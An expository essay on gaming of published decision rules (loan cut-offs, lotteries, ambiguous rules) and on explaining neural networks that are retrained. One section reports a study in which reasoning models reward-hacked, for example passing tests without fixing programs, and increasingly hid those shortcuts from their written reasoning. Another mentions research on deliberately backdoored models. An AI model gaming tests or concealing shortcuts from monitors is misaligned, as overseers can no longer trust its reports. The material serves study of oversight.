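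To set a good cut-off, the lender also needs to know how much it costs applicants to inflate their figures, which researchers have measured in a field experiment in Kenya. Hardt and colleagues found that the problem is manageable when the cost of a change depends on the starting point only in simple ways, as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For such costs, they give an efficient method for learning a rule that is almost as accurate as any published rule can be. For costs in general, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, using modelled gaming. It outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong.

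They do not conclude that decision-makers should always publish their rules. They expected their analysis to show that some published rules perform about as well as secret ones and that other tasks need secrecy. They object to relying on secrecy because it is "not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

### The price of transparency and the price of opacity

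Researchers have tried to quantify the gains and losses from publishing a rule rather than hiding it. Their answers conflict, mostly because they assume different things about what people do when they don't know the rule.

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines the price of transparency as the designer's error when the rule is public divided by its error when the rule is secret. The designer sorts people into a fixed number of classes and assigns each class a value. Its error is the average squared gap between a person's true quality and the value of their class. In the model, everyone reports truthfully when the rule is secret. When it is public, people shade their reports towards the result they want, without penalty. The designer knows statistically how they shade their reports and corrects for this as well as it can.

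The ratio is undefined for the loan example because the secret cut-off makes no errors, so the denominator is zero. It makes more sense for grading. If people's bias varies as much as their quality and is unrelated to it, the ratio is about 1.5 for two classes and about 3.1 for four. The ratio grows because finer grading reduces the error that remains under secrecy but does not remove the distortion from shaded reports.

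Akyol and colleagues assume that secrecy produces honest reports, so the price of transparency in their model can never fall below 1. Their formula therefore measures how much damage gaming does compared with perfect secrecy, and can't show whether secrecy would stop people from gaming.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) assume that people also respond to a secret rule, by guessing it. Their loan applicants estimate the rule from their friends' features and whether the lender accepted those friends, then respond as if the estimate were correct. A crowdsourced project in Germany similarly collected people's data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the decision-maker's error when people respond to their estimate, minus its error when they respond to the published rule.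 A positive price means that hiding the rule makes decisions worse.

In the loan example, a lender with a cut-off of 0.7 makes no errors if it publishes the cut-off, but has an error rate of 20% if it hides the cut-off and applicants guess 0.6. The difference, 20 percentage points, is the price of opacity. Applicants with q between 0.5 and 0.6 move up only to 0.6, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 do nothing because they think they already qualify, so the lender refuses both groups.

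The lender would still wrongly refuse 20% even if applicants guessed the cut-off much more accurately. If they believe it is 0.69, they are wrong only about scores between 0.69 and 0.7, which is 1% of the range. But everyone with q between 0.5 and 0.69 who tries to qualify stops at 0.69, just short of the real cut-off. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the group whose result changes. This group can be much larger than the region of disagreement because people who change their features tend to stop exactly at the boundary.

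This also explains their condition for a positive price. Suppose a published rule errs on 3% of people, and hiding it changes the result for 10%. Hiding the rule can correct errors for at most 3% of people, so it must create new errors for at least 7%, and the total error rises by at least 4 percentage points.

Hiding the rule can also reduce the lender's errors. If the lender keeps its cut-off at 0.5 and applicants guess 0.6, it wrongly accepts those with q between 0.4 and 0.5, who are 10% of applicants. It would have wrongly accepted 20% if it had published the cut-off, so hiding the rule lowers the error by 10 percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues mainly study a firm that adjusts its rule for gaming and then hides it. Secrecy is often a mistake for such a firm, because it has adjusted for gaming that applicants don't know how to do without seeing the rule.

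Knowing what applicants believe would help the lender only partly. If it discovered that they were all aiming for 0.6, everyone with q between 0.4 and 0.6 would have the same score. Half of them deserve loans, but the lender would have to accept or refuse them all. It would make the wrong decision for 10% of all applicants either way, whereas it would make no errors if it published a threshold of 0.7.

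The weak point in this argument is its assumption that applicants treat their guess as certain. Someone who thought the cut-off was probably about 0.69 would be wise to aim a little higher, and in the loan example everyone who deserves a loan could reach 0.7. Caution would therefore remove many of the errors, although it would also lead some people to inflate their scores more than they needed to. Still, Ghalme and colleagues found in simulations on a big dataset of loan requests that the harm from hiding the rule could be quite large, and that it was greatest for people with few social connections.

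### Publication as an incentive

In the models so far, people's responses to a known rule can at best do the decision-maker no harm. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which some responses are useful. A firm wants to hire talented workers but can't observe talent, so it relies on two kinds of feature that it can observe. A causal feature, such as education, makes anyone more productive, and talented people acquire it more easily. A correlational feature, such as wearing glasses, is more common among talented people but doesn't improve their work.

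When the rule is secret, applicants know that education counts and that the firm also uses some correlational feature, but they can't game that feature because they don't know which one it is. When the firm publishes the rule, everyone easily acquires the feature, and it stops predicting anything. Wang and colleagues show that the firm still gains from publishing under a broad set of conditions, even though this is the outcome opponents of transparency fear.

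An example that fits their assumptions shows why. There are 100 applicants, half of them talented, and the job pays a salary of 100. A talented worker produces 150, an untalented one produces nothing, and a degree adds 50 to the output of either. A degree costs a talented person 50 and an untalented person 120. Forty of the talented applicants and 10 of the others wear glasses.

While the rule is secret, one stable outcome is that nobody takes a degree and the firm hires the 50 people with glasses. They produce 6,000 and cost 5,000 in wages, so the firm makes 1,000. After publication, everyone wears glasses, and talented applicants can stand out only by taking a degree. The firm hires all 50 talented applicants, who produce 10,000 for the same wages, so its profit rises to 5,000. The applicants' total gain falls from 5,000 to 2,500 because the talented ones now pay for their degrees.

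This fits the paper's general pattern. When the firm prefers publication, applicants usually prefer secrecy, and vice versa. Both sides can gain when education is moderately costly and talented people have only a slight advantage in acquiring it. Then everyone studies, the firm hires everyone, and the firm benefits from publication if education raises productivity enough.

Publication helps the firm here by destroying a predictor that had made education unnecessary, so the firm may gain most from publishing when the correlational feature predicts talent well. However, a firm that could credibly promise to hire only people with degrees would get the same benefit without revealing anything about glasses. The result is therefore a good answer to the claim that gaming must hurt the firm, but a weaker reason to publish the whole rule. It also depends on a feature that people can improve in a useful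 way, and a tax authority looking for evaders may have nothing comparable to education.

### Hiding a rule that keeps changing

A self-learning system changes its rule repeatedly, and applicants may know the old versions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study this situation in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* People arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker may update its rule after each person. In the public version of the game, each person sees the current rule. In the hidden version, each person knows every past rule but not the current one, and responds to an average of the past rules that gives recent ones more weight. University applicants who see last year's published admission cut-offs are in roughly the same position as people in the hidden version.

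In the loan example, the lender might have used a cut-off of 0.6 last month and 0.7 this month. Applicants who aim for last month's cut-off account for the 20% of wrongful refusals in the table.

Shao and colleagues count the mistakes a decision-maker makes before it settles on a good rule. They assume that some rule would make no mistakes if people knew it and responded to it. Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly people forget old rules. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the factor is about ten. The extra mistakes happen because people keep responding to the wrong rules for a while after the decision-maker has found the right one. Shao and colleagues construct a case in which the decision-maker finds the right rule after one mistake, whether or not it publishes its rules.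 It then makes no more mistakes if its rules are public, but if they are hidden it keeps making them until people's memories fade.

Hiding the rule can also make it harder for the decision-maker to learn from mistakes. When people can see that they cannot qualify, they have no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker observes the true ones. If they have to guess the rule, they may change their features and still fail, and the decision-maker can't tell what the original features were. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of mistakes by the number of starting profiles that could have produced the same final one.

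These worst-case bounds compare a known rule with a rule that people misjudge. They do not cover perfect secrecy, under which nobody responds at all, and the model assumes that people know the old rules exactly. But the model does show that two common defences of secrecy are hard to combine. If an operator keeps its rules secret because they change too quickly to describe and because people would game them, people may still game an outdated version.

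### Publishing a lottery

If people will learn a fixed rule anyway, a decision-maker can publish several rules and choose among them at random. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) analyses a decision-maker that announces a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for each decision. People know everything except which classifier will be drawn for them.

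Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant and uses a cut-off of 0.5 for heads and 0.7 for tails. For a half chance of a loan, it is worth inflating a score by only 0.1, so the coin toss changes how applicants behave.

- Those with q between 0.3 and 0.4 would have inflated their scores to meet a certain cut-off of 0.5. For half a chance it isn't worth it, so they do nothing.
- Those between 0.4 and 0.5 still aim for 0.5, but they get a loan only half the time.
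- Those between 0.5 and 0.6 already have half a chance and don't think the other half is worth the price.

The lender wrongly accepts 5% of applicants and wrongly refuses another 5%. That is half the error of publishing a cut-off of 0.5, but publishing 0.7 leads to no errors, so the lottery is a poor choice here. Geary and Gouk prove that the *best* lottery is never worse than the best single rule, because a lottery can give one rule a probability of 100%. It is strictly better when no single published rule does well and there are several accurate rules that people would have to game in different ways. For example, an undeserving applicant might be able to fake a good payment history or large savings, but not both.

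Geary and Gouk simulated how people would respond to lotteries between two decision trees, using three datasets covering house prices, credit and card fraud. At the level of gaming difficulty that most favoured the lottery, the best pair of trees they found was more accurate than the best single tree by 8, 13 or 15 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The lottery made little difference when gaming was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everybody did.

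They also compared the lottery with a single tree that the decision-maker kept secret. While people knew little about the tree, it did at least as well as the lottery, and much better on two of the datasets. People then began to pool reports of the tree's decisions, one in twenty of which was false. On the card-fraud data, the tree became less accurate than the lottery within 100 reports. The lottery did not lose accuracy this way because people already knew the odds and could not learn the result of a draw that had not yet happened.

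With a lottery for something like a loan, two identical applicants can get different answers, and a refused applicant who is allowed to reapply can keep trying until a draw goes their way. The lender could prevent repeated tries by fixing one draw per person. People would also have to trust that the draws were random, which Geary and Gouk think may require audits or publicly verifiable randomness. They respond to the charge of unfairness by arguing that a single rule strict enough to deter gaming also refuses deserving people, often those least able to game it.

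### Publishing a range of possible rules

A decision-maker can also reveal only part of its rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, imagine an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at both are ready for either test, but those who are good at only one have to decide whether to prepare for the other.

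In the model, the decision-maker publishes a set of possible rules that must include the real one, and a regulator limits how broad the set may be. People don't assign probabilities to the rules. They prepare for the worst case, so they change their features only if the change would get them accepted under every rule in the set.

The simplest option is to publish the formula for the score and give only a range for the cut-off. Suppose the lender says the cut-off lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and secretly uses 0.5. Undeserving applicants can't reach 0.7, so they don't try. Deserving applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 inflate their scores to be safe, although they would have got the loan anyway. The lender makes no errors and 20% of applicants inflate their scores, exactly as if it had published 0.7. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the cut-off always has the same effect as making gaming harder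 under a public rule. Hiding the cut-off can discourage gaming, but it can't make decisions more accurate than they could have been if nobody gamed.

Announcing several possible rules can produce more accurate decisions than announcing one. In a simulation where no single straight line separated deserving from undeserving people, a rule that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate, and a published rule adjusted for gaming was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when two possible rules were announced and 99.2% with three. Each extra rule discouraged more undeserving people from changing their features, while most deserving people could still satisfy all the rules or did not need to.

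In tests on employment data from Alabama, with simulated responses, accuracy at first rose as the regulator allowed wider ranges for the weights, then levelled off. The rule and the ranges had to be designed together. When Hikri and Rosenfeld trained a rule for full publication and only afterwards replaced its weights with ranges, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than guessing. An operator that builds a system and then decides how much of it to hide follows roughly the same procedure.

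A wider range of cut-offs around the same rule also means that people who deserve to pass must raise their scores further to be sure of passing. Deserving loan applicants would need to add an average of 0.04 to their scores to be sure of a loan if the top cut-off were 0.7, and 0.09 if it were 0.8.

All of this depends on applicants planning for the worst. If the lender announces that the cut-off is between 0.5 and 0.7 but uses 0.5, an undeserving applicant with q of 0.45 who takes a chance and aims for 0.55 will get a loan. Hikri and Rosenfeld chose this assumption partly because a decision-maker cannot observe people's beliefs about the odds. But people who buy lottery tickets or speculative shares don't always plan for the worst, and a fraudster who can submit many applications has little reason to.

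### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Modern ciphers such as AES, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, follow this principle. Anyone can read the AES specification, and users keep only their keys secret. Publishing such a cipher makes it more trustworthy because experts anywhere can look for flaws.

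Hardt and colleagues object to secret classifiers for reasons close to Kerckhoffs's, and part of his principle carries over to classifiers. A lender that expects its rule to leak should choose one that still works when applicants know it. It might use proxies that are hard to fake, or raise the cut-off to allow for inflated scores.

The analogy fails because the secret part of a scoring rule, its weights and cut-off, differs from a cipher's key. The key is a random number that its owner can replace at any time without making the cipher less effective. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows more than 10³⁸ possibilities, and encrypted messages give an attacker no practical help in finding it. A lender can't choose weights and a cut-off at random, because they have to predict repayment, and every decision reveals something about them. Someone who could submit test applications with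 scores of their choice would need only seven to locate the cut-off in the loan example to within 0.01, by halving the remaining range each time.

People can also game a scoring rule without learning its weights. Knowing how AES works doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key, but a tax evader may need only one fact, such as how large charitable donations affect the score. If a proxy is only loosely tied to what it is meant to measure, that is a design flaw, and a secret key elsewhere in the system doesn't fix it.

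The random draw in Geary and Gouk's scheme is the nearest equivalent to a cryptographic key, since the decision-maker can publish everything else and nobody can work out the draw from past decisions. Randomization suits tax audits better than lending. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns as well as the suspicious ones, and an honest taxpayer who is selected loses some time. A lender that refuses a creditworthy applicant at random makes the mistake its scoring rule was supposed to prevent.

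## Experiments on explaining models that keep learning

Formal limits on explanation cover whole classes of models, so they are poor guides to any particular one. Experiments can show how much of a given network people can explain today, and how long an explanation stays true once the operator retrains the network. Size and change are separate difficulties. A huge neural network is hard to explain even if a bank freezes it for a year, and a ten-line scorecard, though easy to explain, may need a new explanation each time the bank recalculates it.

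### What individual neurons do

Each neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum and passes on a single number, its activation. Explaining the network would be much easier if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, but for years many researchers believed that most did not. In a famous example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading theory, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts where those concepts don't interfere with each other. If so, researchers have to train another model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the network with its concepts separated, and then study that approximation.

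*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that this is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the original evidence for superposition, which the essay now calls a misreading. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tests, so the large gap between them is only a rough measure of progress.

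Watching a neuron develop during training can change how we interpret it. One neuron first responded to the letter pair "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it responded to unrelated things.

Network design also affects how easily a model can be interpreted. InceptionV1, the image network on which much of the early research was done, had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This supports the view of de Laat and of Kroll and colleagues that opacity is partly a design choice. In this case the more readable design required no sacrifice, because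 engineers had developed the improvements to help deep networks learn.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure. The figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages, which a strict judge could count as a second thing.

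Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they describe a neuron in a small Llama model that fires for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. That doesn't directly confirm Cammarata's estimate, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts at different times without ever contributing both together.

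Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see which ones a model needed to recall a fact. Usually they had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong, though these neurons generally represented related concepts. A complete explanation of even a simple answer may therefore be a long list of items, each easy to read.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already questioned the need for a separate untangling model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that researchers tracing how a language model computes something need no more neurons than they would need features from a sparse autoencoder.

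### How much the descriptions leave out

A description of what a neuron responds to is useful only if it predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions could do this for another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it in plain language. A second AI model, the judge, then worked from the description alone.

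The judge could distinguish passages where a neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" separates a Colorado travel guide from a random page, but it might do worse at separating that guide from one to Utah.

A harder test measured what the descriptions missed. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced the neuron's strong activations with the judge's guesses. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that a substitute could have repaired. The remaining 27% roughly measures what the descriptions leave out for strong activations, which are the ones people can describe best. The test also replaced only one neuron at a time, and if someone replaced every neuron with guesses, the errors might accumulate from layer to layer.

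Weak activations are harder to describe, but they also affect the model's predictions less. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations for each piece of text, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a short explanation, but many activations remain. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model uses only a few of its specialised sub-networks, called experts. The researchers kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts in each layer. In a model with 40 such layers, that would leave 12,800 activations to describe for a single token.

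*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this test on 23 open models to see how the results change with model size. When the same 2.9% rise in loss was allowed, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. Because the largest model has far more neurons in total, it still needed about twenty times as many. An explanation that lists the neurons involved in one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even though bigger models use a smaller share of their neurons.

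An average over ordinary text can also hide rare behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for studying a model's internals was to anticipate what it would do in unexpected situations. If a model behaved dangerously in one conversation in a million, removing the activations responsible would hardly affect its average loss, so the 2.9% figure can't show that those activations are unimportant. The Goodfire papers also don't establish how well their methods work on the leading companies' unpublished models.

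In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who explain neural networks make mistakes similar to one that produced a false finding in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results in the usual way. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Several popular methods for explaining neural networks, including feature attribution and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random and which have therefore learned nothing to explain. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

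The neuron descriptions do reasonably well by this standard, because they make predictions that can fail. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a ten-billion-token collection, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were merely plausible. They also compared neurons with random directions in the network.

These results are far from a complete explanation. In a network with a million neurons, each with two poles, Cammarata's 2–4% would leave 40,000 to 80,000 poles unexplained, and knowing what each of the others does still wouldn't explain how they work together. But nobody could have offered anything close to these results in 2016, when critics wrote that even the builders of such systems might not understand them. An operator that calls its network a black box in 2026 should have to say which methods it has tried.

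### Models that change by the minute

An explanation that took months of research could be out of date by the time it appears. How serious this is depends on how fast the model changes and which parts change.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to learn while people use it. When a user clicks on or likes something, a program combines that action with the information the model had about the user and item to create a training example. Training servers use these examples to adjust the model's parameters, and about once a minute they send the changes to the servers that choose what users see. At one update a minute, the model goes through 1,440 versions a day, or about 43,000 in the month between two retrainings of the lender's credit model.

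ByteDance wants such speed because a user's interests can shift within minutes. A lender would gain little from it, since lenders learn from defaults, which take months to occur.

Even Monolith changes less than you would expect from the number of versions. ByteDance's models usually take up several terabytes, most of it tables in which each entry is a string of numbers learned about one user, video or other item. Only a small share of the entries change in any short period. The remaining parameters, which determine how the model combines the entries, change much more slowly, and ByteDance updates them less often. An explanation of how the model combines the entries might therefore last for some time, while an explanation of why a particular user saw a particular video might apply for only a few minutes.

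Because the two kinds of parameter reach the live system on different schedules, it may combine this minute's entries with an older version of the rest. Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss of quality from this, but an auditor who copied the parameters from the training servers would have a slightly different model from the one choosing videos at that moment.

### Advice to applicants after retraining

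A refused loan applicant may be told what would have changed the decision. This kind of explanation, which researchers call recourse, is among the most useful but also among the most easily invalidated, because people act on it later, when the model may have changed.

Suppose that in January a lender refuses an applicant who earns 26,000 and tells her, correctly, that 30,000 would have been enough. She takes on extra shifts, reaches 30,000 and applies again in March. By then the lender has retrained its model on records that include the winter's defaults, many by borrowers who earned just over 30,000. The new cut-off is 33,000, so the lender refuses her again. The lender can defend each letter because it was correct for the model in use at the time, but the applicant has spent two months following advice that didn't work.

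In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) used data on credit, education and criminal justice to test whether advice on reversing a model's decision still works after the model is retrained. They trained a model on one set of records and used standard methods to generate advice for everyone it refused. They then trained a new model, with the same method and settings, on records from a later period, from another place, or with errors corrected, and checked whether it would accept people who had followed the old advice exactly. All three kinds of change in the data could make the advice fail, even when the advice came from methods designed to account for cause and effect.

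These experiments show that the problem is real, but they may overstate it for a lender that retrains every month. Such a lender adds a few weeks of records to several years of old ones, so its model may change less than one trained on an entirely new sample.

Rawal and colleagues also proved that advice is more likely to fail when it requires a smaller change. Most methods look for the smallest change that would get an applicant accepted, which leaves the applicant just past the cut-off, where even a small rise in the cut-off can exclude them. Suppose the lender expects in January that the March cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 27,000 and 33,000. It could give the applicant on 26,000 any of these targets.

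| Income the lender advises | Rise she needs | Chance that it is enough in March |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 31,500 | 5,500 | 75% |
| 33,000 | 7,000 | 100% |

For linear models, they give a formula for the share of advice that fails when the cut-off moves against applicants. They assume that once the search for advice passes the cut-off, it has the same chance of stopping at every step, so the advice overshoots by varying amounts. If the average overshoot is m and the cut-off rises by d, the share that fails is 1 − e^(−d/m). With an average overshoot of 1,000, about 26% of the advice would fail after a rise of 300, and about 95% after a rise of 3,000.

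Some advice is less fragile. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) considers features that aren't continuous numbers. If a model has a single yes-or-no feature and accepts everyone with a "yes", a small shift in the cut-off changes nothing, but a large enough shift makes it reject everyone. With categories, the risk depends on how many stop being acceptable. If five types of job qualify, the lender recommends one at random, and retraining removes one from the list, then a fifth of the advice fails. Advice to open a savings account may therefore stay valid longer than advice to earn exactly 30,000.

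The advice can also help cause the change. If many applicants reach 30,000 by taking a second job for a month and then leaving it, an income of 30,000 becomes a weaker sign that someone will repay. The next retraining will reflect this and may raise the cut-off, including for people whose pay rise is permanent.

A lender can protect applicants by putting a date on its advice, recommending a target with a margin, or promising to honour the advice for, say, 90 days. Rawal and colleagues think it critical that lenders be able to honour the advice they give. To do so, the lender must accept some people who are too risky under its latest model. If 200 applicants return with incomes between 30,000 and 33,000, and 8% of them default where the lender would normally tolerate 6%, the promise leads to four extra defaults. A lender that finds this too expensive shouldn't present its advice as something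 people can rely on.

### Explanations that change and explanations that last

Retraining can also change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision, as when the lender's model relied on income in March and on rent in April.

Méloux and colleagues count high variance among the weaknesses of current explanation methods, so an explanation may change even when the model does not. An auditor who gets different reasons in March and April should therefore run the method several more times on the saved March model before attributing the difference to retraining. If the reasons vary just as much there, the difference between the months may be noise, and the lender needs a better explanation method before it can tell whether the model has changed.

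The internals of a large language model may be more stable than this suggests, at least when a company adapts an existing model (fine-tuning) rather than training a new one from scratch. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden faults, such as a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger), and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in the original training.

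If that holds more widely, an operator wouldn't have to explain its model from scratch after every update. It could keep the existing descriptions and examine the neurons that had changed most. Shone and Dunlap did something similar when they used comparisons between neurons to build auditing methods that find the hidden behaviour from the parameters alone.

Shone and Dunlap's study of "unlearning" shows why such comparisons are worth making. Companies may want to remove dangerous information from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and they can test the result by asking the model about the subject. Most of the unlearning methods in the study appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A company that judged such an update only by the model's answers would wrongly report that the knowledge was gone.

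None of this helps much when a lender trains a new network every month from random starting parameters. The neuron that tracked missed payments in March may have no counterpart in the same position in April, and someone would have to match up the neurons before reusing any descriptions. The lender could avoid this by starting each month's training from the previous month's parameters.

### A model's own account of its reasoning

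Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training shapes this text too, so an update can make it less informative. It is still tempting to use the text in place of an explanation, because it is in plain language and the model writes it anew for every question, whatever the last update changed.

Companies train reasoning models by rewarding successful answers, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task. For instance, a model that is supposed to fix a program might add code that handles only the test cases, so the tests pass while the program stays broken. To estimate the effect of also training on the written reasoning, Google analysed an existing run that had applied training pressure directly to that text.

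Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), found that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the model by counting those terms would have mistakenly seen a great improvement.

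Someone reading the reasoning would have missed 112 of every 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and 364 of every 1,000 at the end. The number of shortcuts had probably risen as well.

Google also ran a comparable experiment with the reasoning hidden from the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. That first run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its figures don't indicate how often Google's released models take shortcuts without mentioning them. They do show that training can make an explanation less informative without noticeably changing its form.

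Examining a model's internals could provide a check on its written reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a technique for identifying concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. This could reveal a shortcut that the written reasoning omits. But the paper also finds that a much larger share of the model's processing is automatic and that the model cannot report it. Written reasoning would therefore be incomplete even if training gave a model no incentive to leave things out.

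### Saving old versions

The obvious way to deal with a changing model is to keep records. An operator can save each version, log which version made each decision and with what inputs, and use each release unchanged for a fixed period. Each saved version is then a fixed network that people can examine for as long as they like with the best methods available.

This is easy for the lender, because twelve versions a year take little storage. If the refused applicant disputes her January letter, the lender can run the January model again and show that 30,000 would have been enough. The lender can also apply methods that didn't exist when it made the decision. A network that nobody could interpret in 2023 may be much easier to interpret now, if somebody kept a copy.

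Monolith is a harder case because ByteDance takes a full snapshot of the training servers only once a day. The snapshots are mainly for recovering from failures, and they are infrequent because copying several terabytes uses a lot of memory and disk capacity. For a five-terabyte model, daily snapshots add up to about 1.8 petabytes a year, while saving a full copy every minute would take 7.2 petabytes a day. If a user asks why the system recommended a video at 3 p.m., the nearest snapshot could be many hours old.

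The company could try to reconstruct the 3 p.m. model by repeating the training on the same examples from the last snapshot, but the result might not match exactly. Monolith can randomly select which new users and items get an entry in its tables, so the company would have to record those selections, the examples, and the order in which the system processed the examples.

Monolith's own design offers a better solution. Every minute, the training servers already collect the entries that have changed and send them to the live system in a package that Liu and colleagues describe as relatively small. If ByteDance saved these packages, along with the less frequent updates to the rest of the model, it could rebuild any version by applying them in order to a snapshot. This would make it possible to explain past decisions despite the fast updates. The extra storage would cost money, but far less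 than saving a full copy every minute.

Freezing releases would avoid most of this work but slow learning. Liu and colleagues offer a hint that slower learning may sometimes do little harm. When one of Monolith's training servers fails, it loses up to a day of learning, and they found the resulting loss of quality tolerable. However, one failed server holds only part of the model, so this doesn't show that ByteDance could stop updating the whole model for a day without users noticing.

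An applicant also can't learn from records what the next version will do. The saved January model proves that the lender's advice was accurate, but it doesn't get her the loan in March. She needs a promise about the future to get it, such as the 90-day guarantee.

Archiving old versions of a model can conflict with privacy. Monolith deletes the entries of users who have been inactive for a set period, but saved versions would preserve what the system had learned about them, possibly for years. An operator could limit the harm by keeping detailed records only as long as people are entitled to dispute a decision, and by letting auditors query old versions without taking copies.

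## Studies of systems built from many components

A lender that saves every version of its credit model may still be unable to explain a refusal, because the cause may lie in a vendor's fraud filter or in how the filter and the model work together. Some companies run systems of thousands of models. Explanations of the individual parts often don't add up to an explanation of the whole, so dividing the work among many components can make a decision harder to explain, not just slower to explain.

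### Two errors that cancel out

Suppose the vendor's filter rates how suspicious each application is from 0 to 100, and its ratings are always 10 too high, but nobody has noticed. The lender trained its credit model on past records with the same error, so the model has in effect learned to subtract 10. The vendor then discovers and corrects the error. Before the correction, an application that deserved a rating of 40 received a 50, which the model treated as a 40. After the correction, the same application receives a 40, which the model treats as a 30.

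| | Vendor's rating | Learned correction | Rating the lender effectively uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 50 | −10 | 40 | 0 |
| After the fix | 40 | −10 | 30 | −10 |

The vendor's tests show an improvement, and the lender can prove that its own model hasn't changed. Yet every application now looks less suspicious than it should, and some fraudsters will get loans. The description "The model subtracts 10 from the fraud rating" is accurate both before and after the fix, so nobody can detect the problem from it without also knowing what the vendor did.

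Monthly retraining removes the error slowly. If the lender trains on three years of records and only the latest month contains correct ratings, the model will still subtract about 9.7, and a year and a half after the fix it will still subtract about 5. The lender could remove the error much faster by asking the vendor to run the corrected filter on the old applications.

The example is a simplified version of one that Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) gave in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a widely known account of why machine learning systems are expensive to maintain. They sum up the cause as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets the weight on each input in light of all the others, so a change to one input can alter the best use of the rest. Changes to the training settings or to how engineers select the data can have the same effect.

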